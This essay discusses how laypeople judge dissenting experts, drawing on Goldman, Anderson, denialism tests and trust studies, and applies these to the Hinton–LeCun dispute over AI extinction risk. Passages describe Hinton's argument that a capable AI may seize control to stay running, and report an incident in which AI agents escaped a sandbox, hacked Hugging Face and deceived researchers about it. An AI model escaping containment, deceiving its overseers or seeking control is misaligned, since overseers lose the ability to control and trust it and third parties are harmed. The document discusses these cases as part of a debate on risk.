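# How the public and journalists tell a credible expert minority from fringe contrarians, and how this applies to AI extinction risk

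## The problem of judging experts who disagree

Most people cannot check a technical argument for themselves, so they judge it by such signs as who is speaking, how many others in the field agree, who pays the speaker, and whether earlier predictions came true. These signs matter most when qualified people contradict each other, as they do over whether artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's counterpart to the Nobel Prize, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton, who has since won a Nobel, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next few decades at 10 to 20%, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese news report on his interview with the *Guardian*. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*,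 that he is not worried about it "at all".

### What the AI dispute is about

The outcome Hinton fears could happen without malice from the machine or even its user. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reported his example of an AI given the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would see that whoever set the task wanted a better world for people to live in. But Hinton also worries about subgoals, the intermediate aims that a system works out for itself to reach the goal it was given. Staying switched on and having control help with almost any task, so a system much cleverer than its makers might take control from them simply to get things done.

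Here, "AI extinction concern" means the view that advanced AI has a serious chance of causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Bengio is deeply concerned, as are many people inside the industry. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned of a real risk that AI development accelerates beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, though their statement does not mention extinction.

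On the other side, LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, blames the recent cases of AI systems running out of control on poor design and poor human oversight, and calls them "totally preventable". Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, objects to Hinton's number, saying that it isn't based on science or research and that it isn't scientific just because a scientist said it. Hinton replied that he is not making a forecast. He uses the number to convey how serious the risk is, much as hearing that a car had a 10% chance of rolling over would stop you from getting in.

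Neither view is a settled consensus. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. But UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that over 4,000 researchers mostly named other things when asked what worries them most. Individual estimates run from effectively zero to near certainty, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

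### Minorities, contrarians and deniers

Words for people who disagree with their field tend to imply a judgment of them, so a few terms need defining. An expert minority is a group of qualified researchers who hold a view that most of their field does not, and who argue for it by the field's own standards. A contrarian is anyone who publicly rejects a prevailing expert view, whether reasonably or not. Denialism is the rejection of well-established findings by methods that mimic scientific debate, such as fake experts and selective evidence. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) describes a familiar case, in which the tobacco industry worked through the Tobacco Institute and other bodies to convince the public that scientists were still divided over whether smoking causes lung cancer. A marker is a sign, visible to non-experts, that people take as evidence of a speaker's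 credibility.

Credentials do not settle which of these a person is. The philosopher Thomas Grundmann's *Experts* gives the example of Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS. In the AI case, it is not even obvious who the minority are. On whether the risk is big enough to take seriously, a median of 5% means that half the respondents put it at one in twenty or higher, and LeCun is in the minority among the three Turing laureates. But Hinton's side looks like the minority on whether extinction is the thing to worry about most.

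### Goldman's two-expert problem

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the standard formulation of the reader's problem, known as the two-expert problem. A novice hears two people contradict each other, and both claim to be experts. The novice either has no opinions in the field or does not trust those opinions enough to judge by them. Goldman asks whether the novice, while remaining a novice, can have good grounds for trusting one of the two more than the other. Scientists are better placed to judge their peers because they can check a peer's claims against what they already know.

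Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears conflicting eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was really at the scene, and she can learn how good each one's eyesight is. Goldman wants to know what could play the same part when the witnesses are intellectual experts. He suggests five sources of evidence, without claiming that the list is complete:

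1. the arguments each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's;
2. agreement from other experts with one side or the other;
3. appraisals of the two experts by people qualified to judge them, including the appraisals that lie behind degrees and professional posts;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

Try the list on Hinton and LeCun and much of it gives way. Their credentials include the same prize for the same body of work. Agreement is the source that Grundmann ranks highest: he thinks a layperson should first trust science to admit competent people and then follow the view that most or all of them share. That is good advice about the human causes of climate change, his own example, but it yields no verdict where the field has not reached one. (Goldman is warier of counting heads in any case, since experts who merely echo one another add nothing.)

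Experts' interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover, and they can matter a good deal. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. In the AI dispute, though, both camps are open to suspicion. LeCun, who has a new AI company, says that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". Hinton left Google in 2023, saying that only then could he talk freely about the risks. Leaving removed one interest, but it doesn't show that he is right. Since interests don't settle the dispute, outsiders have to turn to arguments and track records.

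### Why the arguments rarely settle it

Goldman divides experts' statements into two classes. Esoteric statements belong to the field of expertise, and a novice cannot tell from her own knowledge whether they are true. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and she may be able to check them. Most premises in an expert's argument are esoteric. How strongly they support the conclusion is also an esoteric question, and the rival expert will usually dispute that too.

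A statement can be esoteric to novices because they don't understand the words, or because they understand the words but can't tell whether the statement is true. The extinction debate, at least as it reaches the public, is full of the second kind, which makes it easy to misjudge. For example, "A very capable system will seek control as a means to its goal" contains no technical vocabulary, so anyone can follow it and find it compelling or silly without having grounds for either reaction. Grundmann goes further and says that whether laypeople find an expert's claim convincing does not correlate with whether it is true, since they often find true theories completely counterintuitive.

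Even when experts agree on the facts, a lay reader may still be unable to tell who is right. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a closed test environment (a "sandbox") and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hinton and LeCun both accept that this happened. Hinton stresses that the agents worked out how to collaborate and then deceived the researchers about what they had done. LeCun answers that they did exactly what they had been asked to do, in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". The break-in is exoteric, meaning that lay readers can check it, but they needed to know what it implies about far more capable systems, which is esoteric.

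Goldman proposes a way round this, which he calls indirect argumentative justification. If one expert has a rebuttal for every piece of evidence her rival offers, and the rival never manages to rebut hers, a novice who cannot assess the rebuttals might still infer that she knows the subject better. Speed and fluency could count as further signs, though Goldman concedes that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have those too. Grundmann doubts that any of these signs is substantial evidence of expertise, because a quack may perform as well as a real expert, or better. Counting only good objections and correct answers would make the test stricter, but the novice would have to be an expert to apply it. Grundmann's argument seems stronger for a single live debate.

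Track records look more promising, because laypeople can sometimes check a statement later that they cannot judge now. Goldman's example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Hardly anyone today could say whether it is true, but anyone there on the day will be able to see for themselves. Someone who keeps getting such things right evidently has a method, especially when there are countless ways to be wrong, as there were for the engineers who had to land a spacecraft on the moon. Grundmann accepts the principle but thinks it applies narrowly, since many disciplines do not make predictions of this kind and laypeople often cannot interpret the results when they do.

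Extinction is close to the worst case for judging experts by their track records. If Hinton's fear comes true, nobody will be left to confirm that he was right. If humanity survives the next few decades, that won't show he was wrong, because survival is likely even with a 10 to 20% risk of extinction. Experts therefore have to be judged on smaller predictions, and the two sides disagree about how those have turned out. Hinton says that AI systems getting loose and communicating with each other seemed like pure fantasy a few years ago and has now happened. Huang says that Hinton's predictions have all been wrong.

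### What a marker is worth

Since no marker amounts to proof, a reader needs some way of saying how much each one should move her. The likelihood ratio does this: it is how much more often a marker appears among credible speakers than among fringe ones. Goldman uses the same quotient to work out what an extra expert's agreement adds, and the arithmetic carries over to any marker:

odds after seeing the marker = odds before × (share of credible speakers who show it ÷ share of fringe speakers who show it)

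In an invented example, 100 people dissent from their field, of whom 50 are credible and 50 are fringe. A marker appears in 80% of the credible dissenters and 20% of the fringe ones, so its likelihood ratio is four. Forty credible dissenters and ten fringe ones therefore have the marker, so the odds that a dissenter who has it is credible are four to one, up from even. For a dissenter without the marker, the odds fall to one to four.

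The result also depends on how many speakers are credible to begin with. If only 10 of the 100 are credible, 8 of those show the marker, along with 18 of the 90 fringe speakers. The marker again multiplies the odds that a speaker is credible by four, from 1:9 to 4:9, but a speaker who shows it is still more likely to be fringe.

Even an impressive marker can't help readers tell credible dissenters from fringe ones if it is equally common in both groups. If 80% of each group have a doctorate, learning that a speaker has one should not change a reader's estimate of which group the speaker belongs to.

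The presence of a marker can also be much stronger evidence than its absence. Grundmann observes that signs of dishonesty or bias are good reasons to stop trusting someone, but their absence does little to show expertise. The ratio explains why. If 1% of credible speakers and 30% of fringe speakers have a known record of faking data, finding such a record divides the odds that a speaker is credible by 30. Finding none multiplies those odds by only about 1.4, because most fringe speakers have no such record either.

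These ratios can change, because fringe speakers who notice that a marker works have a reason to acquire it. In the table, 80% of credible speakers show the marker throughout, and the odds start out even.

| Fringe speakers who show the marker | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a speaker who shows it is credible |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 80% |
| 40% | 2 | 67% |
| 80% | 1 | 50% |
| 95% | 0.84 | 46% |

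In the bottom row, imitators display the marker more often than experts do, so it has become weak evidence against a speaker. Nobody tells the reader about the change. If she learned to rely on the marker when its ratio was four, she will still be 80% confident in speakers who deserve 50%. Goldman, following the legal scholar Scott Brewer, makes this point about an expert's demeanour, which is an especially poor guide wherever people pay well for it, as they do in adversarial court systems. A marker stays useful longer when the easiest way to display it is to have real expertise, as with a long run of precise, correct predictions.

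The ratio bears on a speaker's credibility, but a credible speaker can still be mistaken. Grundmann distinguishes identifying real experts from deciding which of two real experts is the better guide. Markers help more with the first task. They can show that Hinton and LeCun are both worth hearing and still leave a reader unable to tell which of them to believe.

### The markers people use and the markers they should use

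Likelihood ratios show which markers a reader should rely on, but psychologists have to find out by experiment which ones people do rely on. Audiences may be swayed by a marker that is uninformative and ignore one that is very informative.

Goldman's list concerns how people should judge experts, and so does Elizabeth Anderson's work. She argues that a layperson with internet access and basic research skills can reliably judge whom to believe about climate change, but this does not show that people actually do so. As of 2023, Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo knew of no systematic empirical account of how novices choose the experts they trust. The closest they found was Hugo Mercier's review of the evidence on how people assess messages in general. According to Mercier, people consider whether a message fits what they already believe and whether the arguments for it are strong. They also consider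 whether the source had access to the relevant information, has been right before, has a reason to be careful, and agrees with the majority.

The checks people use overlap considerably with Goldman's, which is somewhat reassuring. The worst mismatch is that people judge claims by how well they fit existing beliefs, which, if Grundmann is right, they should not do on specialised questions. This probably works against Hinton in particular, because what he describes used to be science fiction. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo add that political hostility can make people dismiss a source before they apply any of the better checks.

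People can also pick the right marker and still misapply it. In the tobacco case, most experts agreed that smoking causes lung cancer, and siding with the majority was a sound rule. But the industry tried to mislead the public about what most experts believed.

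## Philosophers' tests for telling dissent from denialism

People who always side with most experts will usually be right, but they will sometimes reject a minority view that turns out to be correct. Boaz Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, gives the example of Marshall and Warren, whose theory that bacteria cause peptic ulcers began as a marginal view and became the consensus. Philosophers have looked for tests that would rule out dissent like the tobacco industry's without ruling out dissent like Marshall and Warren's.

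### Who is speaking

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), Elizabeth Anderson sets out criteria that she thinks laypeople can easily use to judge whom to believe about climate change. Cormick and Edelsztein go through these criteria one by one in *Scratching where it doesn't itch* (2026).

Anderson ranks expertise on eight levels. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a science degree in a distant subject. The next two levels are for scientists with doctorates in other fields, who rank higher if their expertise bears on the question, as a statistician's does on a statistical question. The top four levels are for people trained in the field itself. They rank higher if they still do research, higher again if colleagues build on that research, and highest if they lead the field, which major prizes help to show.

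To judge honesty, the layperson looks for conflicts of interest, plagiarism and a habit of presenting only the convenient evidence. Anderson also asks whether a speaker responds to other people's evidence and arguments. Someone who keeps repeating a claim and ignores attempts to refute it shows what she calls dialogic irrationality. Suppose a critic of evolution says that there are no transitional fossils between species. If a palaeontologist lists the links in the evolution of the whale and the critic just repeats the claim, even a listener who knows nothing about whales can see that he has not answered.

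The last criterion is consensus, which laypeople can look up in literature reviews, surveys of experts and statements by leaders of the field. Anderson advises them to suspend judgment until the trustworthy experts agree, and then to accept that view even if a handful of scientists dissent.

Peter Duesberg, the virologist who denied that HIV causes AIDS, shows why laypeople need the consensus criterion. He would rank high on the ladder, so they could not have judged him unreliable from his credentials alone. But laypeople who applied the same criterion to Marshall and Warren's theory would have rejected it for as long as most experts did. The criterion is still worth using if most people who dissent from a settled consensus are wrong, as they presumably are.

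Cormick and Edelsztein object that Anderson's criteria suit climate change much better than other controversies. Climate deniers, like the tobacco industry before them, tell the public that scientists disagree. This concedes that agreement among scientists would be good evidence, so a layperson who finds that scientists do agree can answer them. Flat-earthers and anti-vaccine campaigners admit that a consensus exists but attribute it to a massive deception, so pointing to the consensus doesn't persuade them. The objection seems stronger against using the criteria to change other people's minds than against using them to form one's own view. A reader with no prior view about vaccines could still apply the criteria and get the right answer, but she would have to trust the journals and academies where she looked up the consensus, and the criteria don't give her a reason to.

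### How the dissenters argue

In *Denialism*, Diethelm and McKee (2009) look at dissenters' methods rather than at who the dissenters are. They use Mark and Chris Hoofnagle's definition, on which denialism imitates a legitimate debate where there is none, because scientists already agree. They list five techniques and say that denialists use some or all of them in a concerted way. The climate website Skeptical Science recommended the list to its readers in *The 5 characteristics of scientific denialism*, and a later version is known by the acronym FLICC. The examples in the table are Diethelm and McKee's.

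| Technique | Name in FLICC | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alleging a conspiracy | Conspiracy theories | Tobacco companies described academic research on smoking as the product of an "anti-smoking industry" |
| Using fake experts | Fake experts | Philip Morris recruited scientists, its "Whitecoats", to counter the evidence on second-hand smoke |
| Selectivity | Cherry-picking | Campaigners against vaccines relied on a paper about 12 children with autism, although 10 of its 13 authors later retracted the suggested link |
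| Impossible expectations | Impossible expectations | Philip Morris promoted a standard that would have disregarded any study in which exposure did not more than double the odds of disease |
| Misrepresentation and logical fallacies | Logical fallacies | Pro-smoking groups used Hitler's support for some anti-smoking campaigns to portray tobacco control as Nazi |

Diethelm and McKee think that scientists who meet these techniques should expose them instead of debating the subject, because debate only works between people who accept its rules. That is reasonable advice for scientists who already know the other side is wrong, but the list is less useful to a reader who is trying to find out. Diethelm and McKee define fake experts as people who claim expertise but hold views "entirely inconsistent with established knowledge", so a real expert could count as a fake one simply by dissenting. Selectivity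 has a similar problem. Anyone with a new and unpopular theory will cite a few isolated papers, because there may be no others.

Michael Siegel's experience shows how the denialist label can be misapplied. Siegel, a tobacco-control researcher, has testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities and has published on the serious harm that second-hand smoke does to bar and restaurant workers. His paper *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects of secondhand smoke exposure?* criticises anti-smoking groups for making inaccurate claims about the effects of exposure. He says that people in the movement responded by accusing him of taking tobacco money and that an email discussion list expelled him. Reason's *If You Question the Deadliness of Secondhand Smoke* cites him in attacking Diethelm and McKee, who had put doubters of second-hand smoke's dangers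 in the same category as people who deny that HIV causes AIDS. Siegel does not fit Diethelm and McKee's definition, because he accepts that second-hand smoke is dangerous and disputes particular claims about how. But a reader who knew only that he criticised the anti-smoking movement, and that its members suspected his funding, could easily have taken him for a denialist.

Unlike Diethelm and McKee, who list symptoms, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a definition. He treats science denial as one of two forms of pseudoscience. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008), he discusses a definition under which a claim is pseudoscientific if it conflicts with the most reliable knowledge currently available and belongs to a doctrine whose main proponents try to pass it off as the most reliable knowledge. He illustrates the second condition with a biochemist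 who runs a series of sloppy experiments. She is just a bad scientist if the experiments are on unrelated subjects, but she is doing pseudoscience if she keeps presenting them as proof that a certain protein has a role in muscle contraction that no other scientist accepts.

Some pseudoscience promotes a theory of its own, as astrology and homeopathy do. Hansson calls pseudoscience that attacks an accepted theory science denial. Homeopaths tend to say that their theory agrees with mainstream science, whereas deniers usually claim that there is a scientific controversy when there is none. Opponents of relativity theory were already doing this in the 1930s.

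Hansson's definition handles the ulcer case well, because what counts as the most reliable knowledge changes over time. Newton's theory of gravity was excellent science in the nineteenth century, but claiming today that it is more than a very useful approximation would be pseudoscience. The drawback is that only specialists can say what the most reliable knowledge is. Hansson accepts this, and thinks talk of a line between science and pseudoscience is misleading because it suggests that anyone could see which side a claim is on. A lay reader who knows his definition therefore still needs an expert to tell her whether a particular claim is denial.

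### What harm the dissent does

Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, look for a way to judge dissent that doesn't depend on the dissenters' motives. They ask what was wrong with an offer by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, of $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Scientists often set out to obtain a particular result, and ambition or money can help science by spreading researchers across many lines of work. Dissent from people who care only about politics or profit probably does harm, but outsiders can rarely establish that someone has no other motive, and some dissenters are sincere anyway.

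Biddle and Leuschner's main case is the "hockey stick" graph, published by Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes in 1998, which shows temperatures in the northern hemisphere rising steeply in the twentieth century. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, attacked it in a 2003 paper that used an incorrect version of the data. In a second paper, in 2005, they argued that the graph's shape came from a statistical choice, but their own method had discarded the warming pattern as noise. Climate scientists soon dismissed both papers. A senator nevertheless used the first against a climate bill, and a congressman sent Mann a long list of demands about his funding, data and computer code, which took up much of his time and led him to consult lawyers. Biddle and Leuschner argue that dissent like this holds back knowledge because scientists have to answer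 the same objections repeatedly and become afraid to study some subjects or to state their conclusions as strongly as they think right.

They conclude that dissent from a hypothesis is harmful to inquiry if it meets four conditions together:

1. wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science;
2. the dissenting research violates established standards;
3. the research avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public;
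4. those two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

Producers here are the industries that would lose if scientists wrongly found their products harmful, and the public loses if scientists wrongly find them safe. Some industry-funded research on bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles human oestrogen, illustrates the second and third conditions. The researchers used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen. This choice made them less likely to find harm, and it broke the toxicologists' rule that the test animal should be able to respond to the substance.

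The harm done by poor dissenting research depends on who is ready to spread it, so the same paper could be harmful in one society but not in another. Biddle and Leuschner imagine someone publishing a shoddy attack on Einstein's claim that simultaneity is relative. No industry stands to lose money from the theory, so nobody would summon physicists before Congress or hack their emails, and physics would carry on undisturbed.

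The account is a better guide to which dissent is harmful than to whom a reader should believe, because only one of its four conditions, the violation of standards, bears directly on whether the dissenters are wrong. The others concern how much harm a mistake would do and who would suffer it.

### Whether a test can spare good dissent

In the most sustained criticism of such tests, *The Fight Against Doubt*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that all the proposed criteria for identifying bad dissent are flawed. Furman explains in a review of the book that every test they consider risks excluding useful disagreement too. Excluding people with a financial stake, for example, would also exclude some defenders of the mainstream view. Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety, has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair of the IPCC, had investments in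 alternative energy. Tests that look for bad faith or missing credentials are flawed as well.

Miller sets out two objections to Biddle and Leuschner's account. The first is that their conditions about producers miss obvious cases of harmful dissent. Denying that HIV causes AIDS, or that vaccines are safe, costs drug companies money. Miller points out that this doesn't strictly refute the account, because Biddle and Leuschner claimed only that dissent meeting their conditions is harmful, not that all harmful dissent meets them. The second objection is that the two sides may disagree about whether anyone has violated a standard. In the hockey-stick dispute, for example, one group saw a signal where the other saw noise. Specialists could settle the question, but laypeople had to take their word for it.

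The seriousness of this problem depends on how the test is used. A journal or government that wants to shut dissenters out must take great care not to exclude the next Marshall and Warren. A reader who is only deciding how far to trust someone can accept a less accurate test, because she can change her mind later. A test that catches many fringe dissenters and a few good ones still has a useful likelihood ratio. So de Melo-Martín and Intemann make a strong case against using these tests to exclude people, but a weaker one against using them as evidence.

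They propose leaving the dissenters alone and building warranted trust in scientists instead. *Fighting Doubt by Promoting Warranted Trust* argues that dissent does the most damage where laypeople lack such trust. South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki turned to scientists outside the mainstream because he suspected that the mainstream view of AIDS was racist, and Furman puts the resulting avoidable deaths at 330,000. Without that suspicion, a few marginal virologists would have had little influence.

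Miller thinks that a test is still possible. On his account, dissent is inappropriate if any one of three things is true of it:

- it came about, or became a basis for public action, through a politically illegitimate process, such as massive lobbying;
- accepting it would distribute the risks of error unjustly;
- it sets the bar for evidence so high or low that the results mean nothing, or so as to rule out an unwelcome result in advance.

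The fairness condition replaces Biddle and Leuschner's two conditions about producers, so it can cover AIDS denial, which puts patients at risk regardless of what it costs drug companies. In the condition about evidence, Miller answers the complaint that standards are open to dispute by allowing them to vary within limits. By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. A threshold of 6% would be just as acceptable, but 45% would admit results that are hardly better than chance. Miller's example of ruling out a result in advance is an industry researcher who fed ladybirds genetically modified corn. Almost all of them were dead after eight days. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe.

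An obvious objection is that a view can have unfair consequences and still be true. Miller replies that value judgments enter into research at many points, so flawed values lead to flawed claims. That reply seems too quick, because the evidence for a conclusion that happens to suit large companies can still be sound. The condition about evidence is much more convincing than the other one, but applying it takes specialist knowledge, such as knowing what the ladybirds would have done on the eighth day.

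Miller also considers disputes in which the sides disagree about the risks themselves. AIDS deniers said that the drugs caused the symptoms, so in their view it was treatment that put patients at unfair risk. Miller recommends going by whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge. A consensus probably does if the researchers mean the same things by their terms, draw on several independent kinds of evidence, and come from varied backgrounds and political camps. Miller thinks that the medical consensus on HIV meets these conditions, and that the deniers' personal investment in their theory explains their dissent better than knowledge does. In Copernicus's case, he concludes that neither side's view rested on knowledge. Copernicus was right that the planets circle the sun, but he couldn't explain why the earth seems to stand still, and the Church was keeping the opposing consensus in place.

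### Whether novices should try at all

All these tests require some judgment from a person who knows the field. Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that this is unavoidable and that we should stop trying to solve Goldman's two-expert problem. He accepts that the usual criteria, including Goldman's and Anderson's, are the right ones and that people do use them, but he denies that they can solve the problem for someone who doesn't know whom to trust.

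Even consensus, which looks like the easiest criterion to check, takes expertise to assess. Climate contrarians raise Goldman's worry about echoing when they say that climate scientists merely copy one another. But all scientists rely on colleagues. A biologist, for example, accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust and drops lines of research that others have abandoned. Telling sensible reliance from groupthink takes detailed knowledge of the field. Levy makes the same argument about track records, biases and debating performance, each of which requires the novice to judge something that only an expert can.

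Levy compares this to epistemic trespassing, in which an expert passes judgment on a question in another field. Philosophers regard trespassers as unreliable. If a distinguished physicist is unreliable on epidemiology, he asks, why would someone with no scientific training be better at judging which epidemiologists are right?

The criteria can extend trust that a person already has. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust the people they employ, and a climate sceptic will trust the people employed by the institutions he trusts. He usually does check credentials, but he starts by trusting the wrong institutions, so checking more carefully won't change his mind. Levy would rather change the information environment, so that reliable news sources reach more people and real experts are more visible than charlatans. He cites as a precedent how trade associations and governments found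 ways to vouch for goods once buyers no longer knew the sellers.

Levy's argument is persuasive about long-running disputes, and he explains why they look hopeless. When a criterion gives a clear answer, people use it and the dispute ends, so the disputes that last are the ones the criteria can't settle. This also limits his conclusion, because the criteria may have helped settle many disputes that are now forgotten. Levy allows that a reminder to check someone's funding or credentials can help. Avitabile and Demichelis, writing in the same year, still regard Anderson's epistemic responsibility as a crucial part of what makes an expert worth trusting.

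### When there is no consensus to deny

In all of Diethelm and McKee's examples, scientists overwhelmingly agree. Their definition doesn't apply without that agreement, because the debate is then legitimate. Hansson's account doesn't apply either, because a controversy can't be fake if experts are really divided. Experts are divided on AI extinction, so neither Hinton nor LeCun is a denialist in these senses, although people in the dispute have used the word.

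People can still deny narrower facts that are well established. For example, anyone who says that no serious researcher worries about extinction, or that experts agree AI will cause it, is misreporting the field.

Anderson's ladder puts both Hinton and LeCun on the top rung. Her test for dialogic irrationality concerns how a person responds to another's argument, so it can be applied without a consensus. LeCun passes it on the Hugging Face break-in because he accepts the facts and offers a rival explanation. Critics would fail if they kept calling Hinton's number unscientific without addressing his reply that it is not a forecast. Hinton would also fail if he began presenting the number as a measurement.

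Because there is no consensus, Anderson's advice is to suspend judgment. But someone who is undecided about whether AI will cause extinction has not ruled it out, and so can hardly share LeCun's complete lack of worry. LeCun's supporters could reply that this reasoning would require us to worry about every catastrophe that nobody has disproved. That is a good reply when only cranks predict the catastrophe, but it is harder to maintain when many AI researchers take the danger seriously.

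Logical fallacies are the easiest denialist technique to look for without a consensus. LeCun calls the recent incidents "totally preventable", but it doesn't follow that people will prevent the next ones. Hinton says that something that seemed like fantasy a few years ago has now happened, but other things that seem like fantasy may never happen. An outsider can also spot impossible expectations, such as a sceptic's demand for a measured probability of an event that has never occurred, or a worried researcher's demand for proof that no future system could ever escape control. Cherry-picking is harder to spot, because an outsider would need to know the rest of the evidence. The charge of using fake experts makes no sense without a consensus, because Diethelm and McKee define fake experts by their conflict with established knowledge.

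Biddle and Leuschner's conditions do not mention a consensus, but they can count only against sceptics of AI extinction risk. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis that advanced AI could cause extinction would be about as severe a mistake as anyone could make, and wrongly accepting it would cost AI companies a great deal. The condition that these risks fall on different people fits less well, since the companies' staff would die too. Whether sceptical research harms inquiry then depends mostly on whether it violates established standards, and there don't seem to be any for estimating the chance of something unprecedented. The conditions could never count against concern about extinction, however poor the research behind it, because that concern does not favour producers over the public. This does not show that the concern is sound, since Biddle and Leuschner don't claim that their conditions identify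 all harmful dissent.

Levy's advice to extend existing trust gives little direction either, at least to readers who rely on scientific institutions, because the same institution gave both men its highest prize. Miller's fairness condition applies to both camps, since the public would bear much of the harm from either mistake. Caution could delay useful medicines if Hinton is wrong, and people could die if LeCun is wrong. But the two men disagree about how likely these outcomes are, so Miller would have the reader go by whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge. With experts this divided, the most likely verdict is that neither does, which is also Miller's verdict on Copernicus's day. One of the views may still be true, but the reader cannot use the fairness condition to determine which camp is asking the public to run the unfair risk.

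## Credentials and the question of who counts as an AI expert

Before hearing an expert's views, an audience often knows only her credentials, such as a degree, a professorship or a prize. People take credentials as a sign of competence, but they also judge the expert's honesty and motives, and sometimes they decide whether her credentials count only after hearing her conclusion.

### What people look for in an expert

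Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, divide epistemic trustworthiness into three parts. They use the term for a listener's judgement of how far to rely on a source for knowledge. The parts are expertise, which is what the source knows; integrity, which covers honesty and keeping to scientific standards; and benevolence, which is good will towards others. In their questionnaire, the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory, people rate an expert on 14 pairs of opposites, such as competent–incompetent, honest–dishonest and moral–immoral. They developed it with 237 people who had read a blog post by a fictitious scientist, and found the same three parts when another 345 people filled it in.

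They then tested what affects each part by having 137 people read a short post about neurology and descriptions of six men who might have written it. The table gives the average ratings out of seven.

| Possible author | Expertise | Integrity | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student, three semesters in | 3.80 | 4.62 | 4.45 |
| Internationally recognised professor of neurology | 6.37 | 4.99 | 5.01 |
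| Neurologist reported for withholding findings that contradicted his earlier results | 4.75 | 2.40 | 2.51 |
| Neurologist who campaigns for scientists to publish all their data | 5.90 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Neurologist accused of releasing a drug for profit without adequate research on side effects | 4.74 | 2.41 | 1.88 |
| Neurologist who wants his research to help patients and society | 5.91 | 5.67 | 5.87 |

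The professor scored over two and a half points higher than the student on expertise but less than half a point higher on integrity, so his title did little to make him seem honest. Misconduct had much wider effects. The neurologist who withheld findings and the one who campaigned for open data had the same job, but their expertise ratings differed by more than a point.

There is some reason to think that a scientist who hides awkward results knows less than he appears to. But this also means that an opponent can make a scientist seem less expert without saying anything about his science. When LeCun says that people in AI safety usually have an agenda to push, he is questioning their integrity. If these results carry over, some listeners will conclude that those people also know less about AI. Hendriks and colleagues did not test that. Their participants were mostly young and well educated,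 and each rated all six authors in turn, which probably sharpened the contrasts.

### The same credentials, judged differently

Few of those participants probably cared which neurologist was right. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) studied climate change, nuclear waste disposal, and laws that let people carry concealed handguns, subjects on which Americans already took sides. They showed about 1,500 US adults a fictional scientist who had a doctorate from one leading university, a post at another, and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Everyone saw the same credentials, but some read an excerpt in which he called the risk high, and others read one in which he called it low. Participants then said whether he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert on the subject.

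Participants were much more likely to accept a scientist as an expert when he took the side their values would predict. Kahan and colleagues compared egalitarian, community-minded people, who tend to take environmental risks seriously, with people who favour hierarchy and individual freedom, who tend to doubt them. When the scientist said climate change was a serious risk, the egalitarians were over 70 percentage points more likely than the others to accept him as an expert. When he said the evidence was unsettled, they were over 50 points less likely to. The gaps were also large for handguns, and smaller for nuclear waste.

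Good evidence that the planet is warming would justify thinking less of a professor who denies it, but few of the participants can have had such evidence, and the two groups moved in opposite directions. Judging expertise by agreement also undermines the marker that Anderson and Grundmann rely on most, because people who count only those who agree with them as experts will find that the experts agree with them. Kahan and colleagues did not ask about AI, and how far their result applies to it probably depends on how closely opinions about extinction come to follow political loyalties.

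### Counting publications

Publication records look like a firmer credential, since a reader's values can't change how many papers someone has written. In 2010 William Anderegg, a biologist in training at Stanford, and three colleagues used these records to compare climate researchers who were convinced that human emissions cause most recent warming with those who were not. They began with 1,372 people who had signed public statements on the subject or written for the IPCC, and excluded those with fewer than 20 papers. According to Scientific American's *Experto Crede*, 908 researchers remained, 93 of them unconvinced. The cutoff removed about 80% of the unconvinced, and those who remained made up 2.5% of the 200 most prolific researchers.

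Anderegg reasoned that expertise is narrow. Cardiologists don't prescribe chemotherapy, and a physicist or geologist with a doctorate is a scientist but not a climate scientist.

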